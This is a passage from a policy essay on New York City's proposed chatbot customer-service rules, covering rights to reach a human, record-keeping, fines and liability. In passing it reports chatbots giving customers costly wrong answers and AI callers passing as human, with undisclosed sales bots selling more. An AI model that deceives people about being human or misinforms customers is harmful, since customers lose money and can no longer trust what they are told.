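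Press accounts differ on how strong the right to reach a person would be. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a human agent quickly. Brinsa's more detailed account describes only the presumption discussed earlier, which a business could try to rebut. It also lists seven alternatives, including a contact form and an e-mail address, for times when nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long.

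At least once a year, businesses would have to compile figures on contacts resolved without a transfer and on customers who return within 72 hours. These are close to the two measures in the hotel's pilot. The usefulness of the first figure depends on how the business defines "resolved", and a company that counts every closed chat as resolved would be reporting the containment rate again. The required records would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative but, as Brinsa points out, not whether anyone then corrected the bill.

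Violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed, plus fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a faulty system counted as a single violation, the fine would be $525, but if each of 1,000 badly treated customers counted separately, it would be about $3.5 million.

The proposal also includes a general rule that relying on a technology is no defence to violating any law the department enforces. Three city agencies had said much the same in a joint statement in September, so the proposal would mainly turn an existing position into a formal rule. It would rule out the kind of argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* attributed to the airline, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

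The city had not adopted the rules by mid-November. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert dated 17 November, lists them as proposed, and the public hearing was due two days later. The department's last comparable rule, on cancelling subscriptions, gives some idea of the timing. The city published that proposal on 8 April 2026, according to National Law Review's *NYC Mayor and DCWP Commissioner Announce...* (2026), and the rule took effect on 1 October, according to New York City's *Click to Cancel*. At the same pace, the chatbot rules would take effect in mid-April 2027, followed by a transition period for companies.

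None of these provisions requires a business to assess whether it needs a chatbot. They could still encourage businesses to compare a chatbot with a help page, because a company that has to count unresolved and repeated contacts every year will have half of the figures it needs. It would have to collect the same figures for its help page voluntarily.

### Rights to a person and duties to disclose

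New York State has long guaranteed cable-television subscribers access to a person. *Telephone availability and answer standards; customer service center*, a section of the state's compiled regulations (N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs.), requires every cable company to keep a telephone line open around the clock. In the text current in October 2024, trained representatives must be available to callers during normal business hours. Outside those hours a machine may answer, but a trained representative must respond on the next business day.

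The cable rule is simpler than the city's proposal and harder to evade, because it contains no presumption to argue about. It also puts automation where it helps most, at night, when calls would otherwise go unanswered. But its requirements for staffing a telephone line suit a large company with many subscribers better than a shop with three employees.

The EU's AI Act focuses on disclosure, requiring chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This changes very little for a chat window on a website, since 98% of people who saw no label in the persuasion experiment described earlier already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosure matters more on the telephone, where a synthetic voice can pass for a person. At least one caller's family thought Woolworths' Olive was claiming to be human.

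Having to disclose that a chatbot isn't a person can affect the decision to launch it if the business depends on people not noticing. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a chatbot making sales calls sold as much as a proficient employee when it was undisclosed, but less than a beginner when it was disclosed. A company that has to disclose such a caller may decide that it isn't worth having. A parcel carrier gains nothing if customers mistake its chatbot for a person, so having to label the chatbot gives the carrier no reason to compare it with the tracking page.

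### Three objections

Companies can object to the burden of keeping the records. To count customers who return within 72 hours, a business has to recognise them. That is easy on the telephone, where most callers have the same number each time, but many website visitors are anonymous. The business might have to make people log in or store something that identifies them, which would annoy some customers and increase the amount of personal data that could be stolen. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by accepting a count from a random sample of customers who agree to a follow-up question.

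Small firms may also be unable to staff a telephone line. Suppose a repair shop's automated system handles 2,000 contacts a year. Paying someone $20 an hour to answer the telephone forty hours a week would cost $41,600 a year. If the shop could offer callbacks instead, and one contact in ten led to a ten-minute call, the work would take about 33 hours a year and cost under $700. The objection is therefore strong against a rule like the one for cable companies but fairly weak against the city's proposal, which allows callbacks and e-mail when nobody is free. California's 15-minute limit, due in January 2027, is less flexible than the city's proposal.

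A third complaint is that the proposal punishes bad service whether or not AI caused it, so a telephone menu from the 1990s falls under the same rules as a new chatbot. Treating them differently would be odd, because a rule for AI alone would give companies a reason to go back to a bad menu.

The objection is stronger when it comes to human service. The rules apply only when technology does nearly all the communicating, so they would apparently not cover a call centre whose employees give equally useless answers, or a shop that never answers the phone. A business could then reduce its legal risk by switching off a mediocre chatbot and offering nothing in its place, which would leave some customers worse off.

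### Does liability change the decision or only add a disclaimer?

The first section's formula for net gain counts harm to customers in full, but a company's own accounts include that harm only if somebody makes the company pay for it. Liability is supposed to do this, and the hotel example shows how much of the harm the company has to pay for before its decision changes.

Suppose the hotel's software supplier now includes the chatbot for free. Each year, the hotel would save $1,600 in staff time, while its guests would save waiting time worth $800 but lose $4,000 through wrong answers. A hotel that looks only at its own accounts would switch the chatbot on, even though the hotel and its guests together would lose $1,600 a year.

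The hotel would lose $2,400 a year if all 200 guests who got a costly wrong answer claimed their $20 back, so it would leave the chatbot off. If only ten claimed, it would pay $200 and still be $1,400 ahead. Liability would change the decision only if at least 80 guests claimed, and few people pursue a hotel over a taxi fare. Private claims are therefore most likely to influence companies whose mistakes cost each customer a lot, such as insurers and banks.

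A public agency can help with small losses because it can demand restitution for everyone at once. If the city treated the hotel's wrong answers as a violation, the hotel would owe $4,000 plus a first fine of $525. This would deter the hotel only if its chance of being caught in a given year were above about 35%, which is unlikely for one hotel among more than 200,000 small businesses. A third violation, at $3,500, would cost more than two years of savings, so the fines matter more to a company already caught.

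That chance may be rising. WilmerHale reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The department now can't challenge a practice as unconscionable without completing a long rulemaking process. The UNCAP Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would let it move faster against practices that exploit a customer's lack of knowledge or give very poor value for the price.

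The cheapest response to liability is a disclaimer, such as the stronger warnings New York put on its own business chatbot, but a disclaimer doesn't reduce the harm if nobody reads it. One that works can remove the reason for having the chatbot. If the hotel's guests asked the chatbot 8,000 questions a year and a warning led them to take one in ten of those questions to the front desk, the 800 visits would cancel the whole saving in staff time.

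It is hard to tell from public evidence whether liability has led companies to drop unneeded chatbots. Car dealers switched theirs off after the one-dollar Tahoe incident, but embarrassment would explain that just as well as fear of a lawsuit. Legal advice to companies suggests that the first effect of liability is more paperwork. WilmerHale tells clients to list their customer-service chatbots, comment on the proposed rules before the text is final, and decide in advance who will respond if the department calls. It does not suggest asking whether each chatbot does better than a help page, though a company that has already made the list could do so with little extra work.
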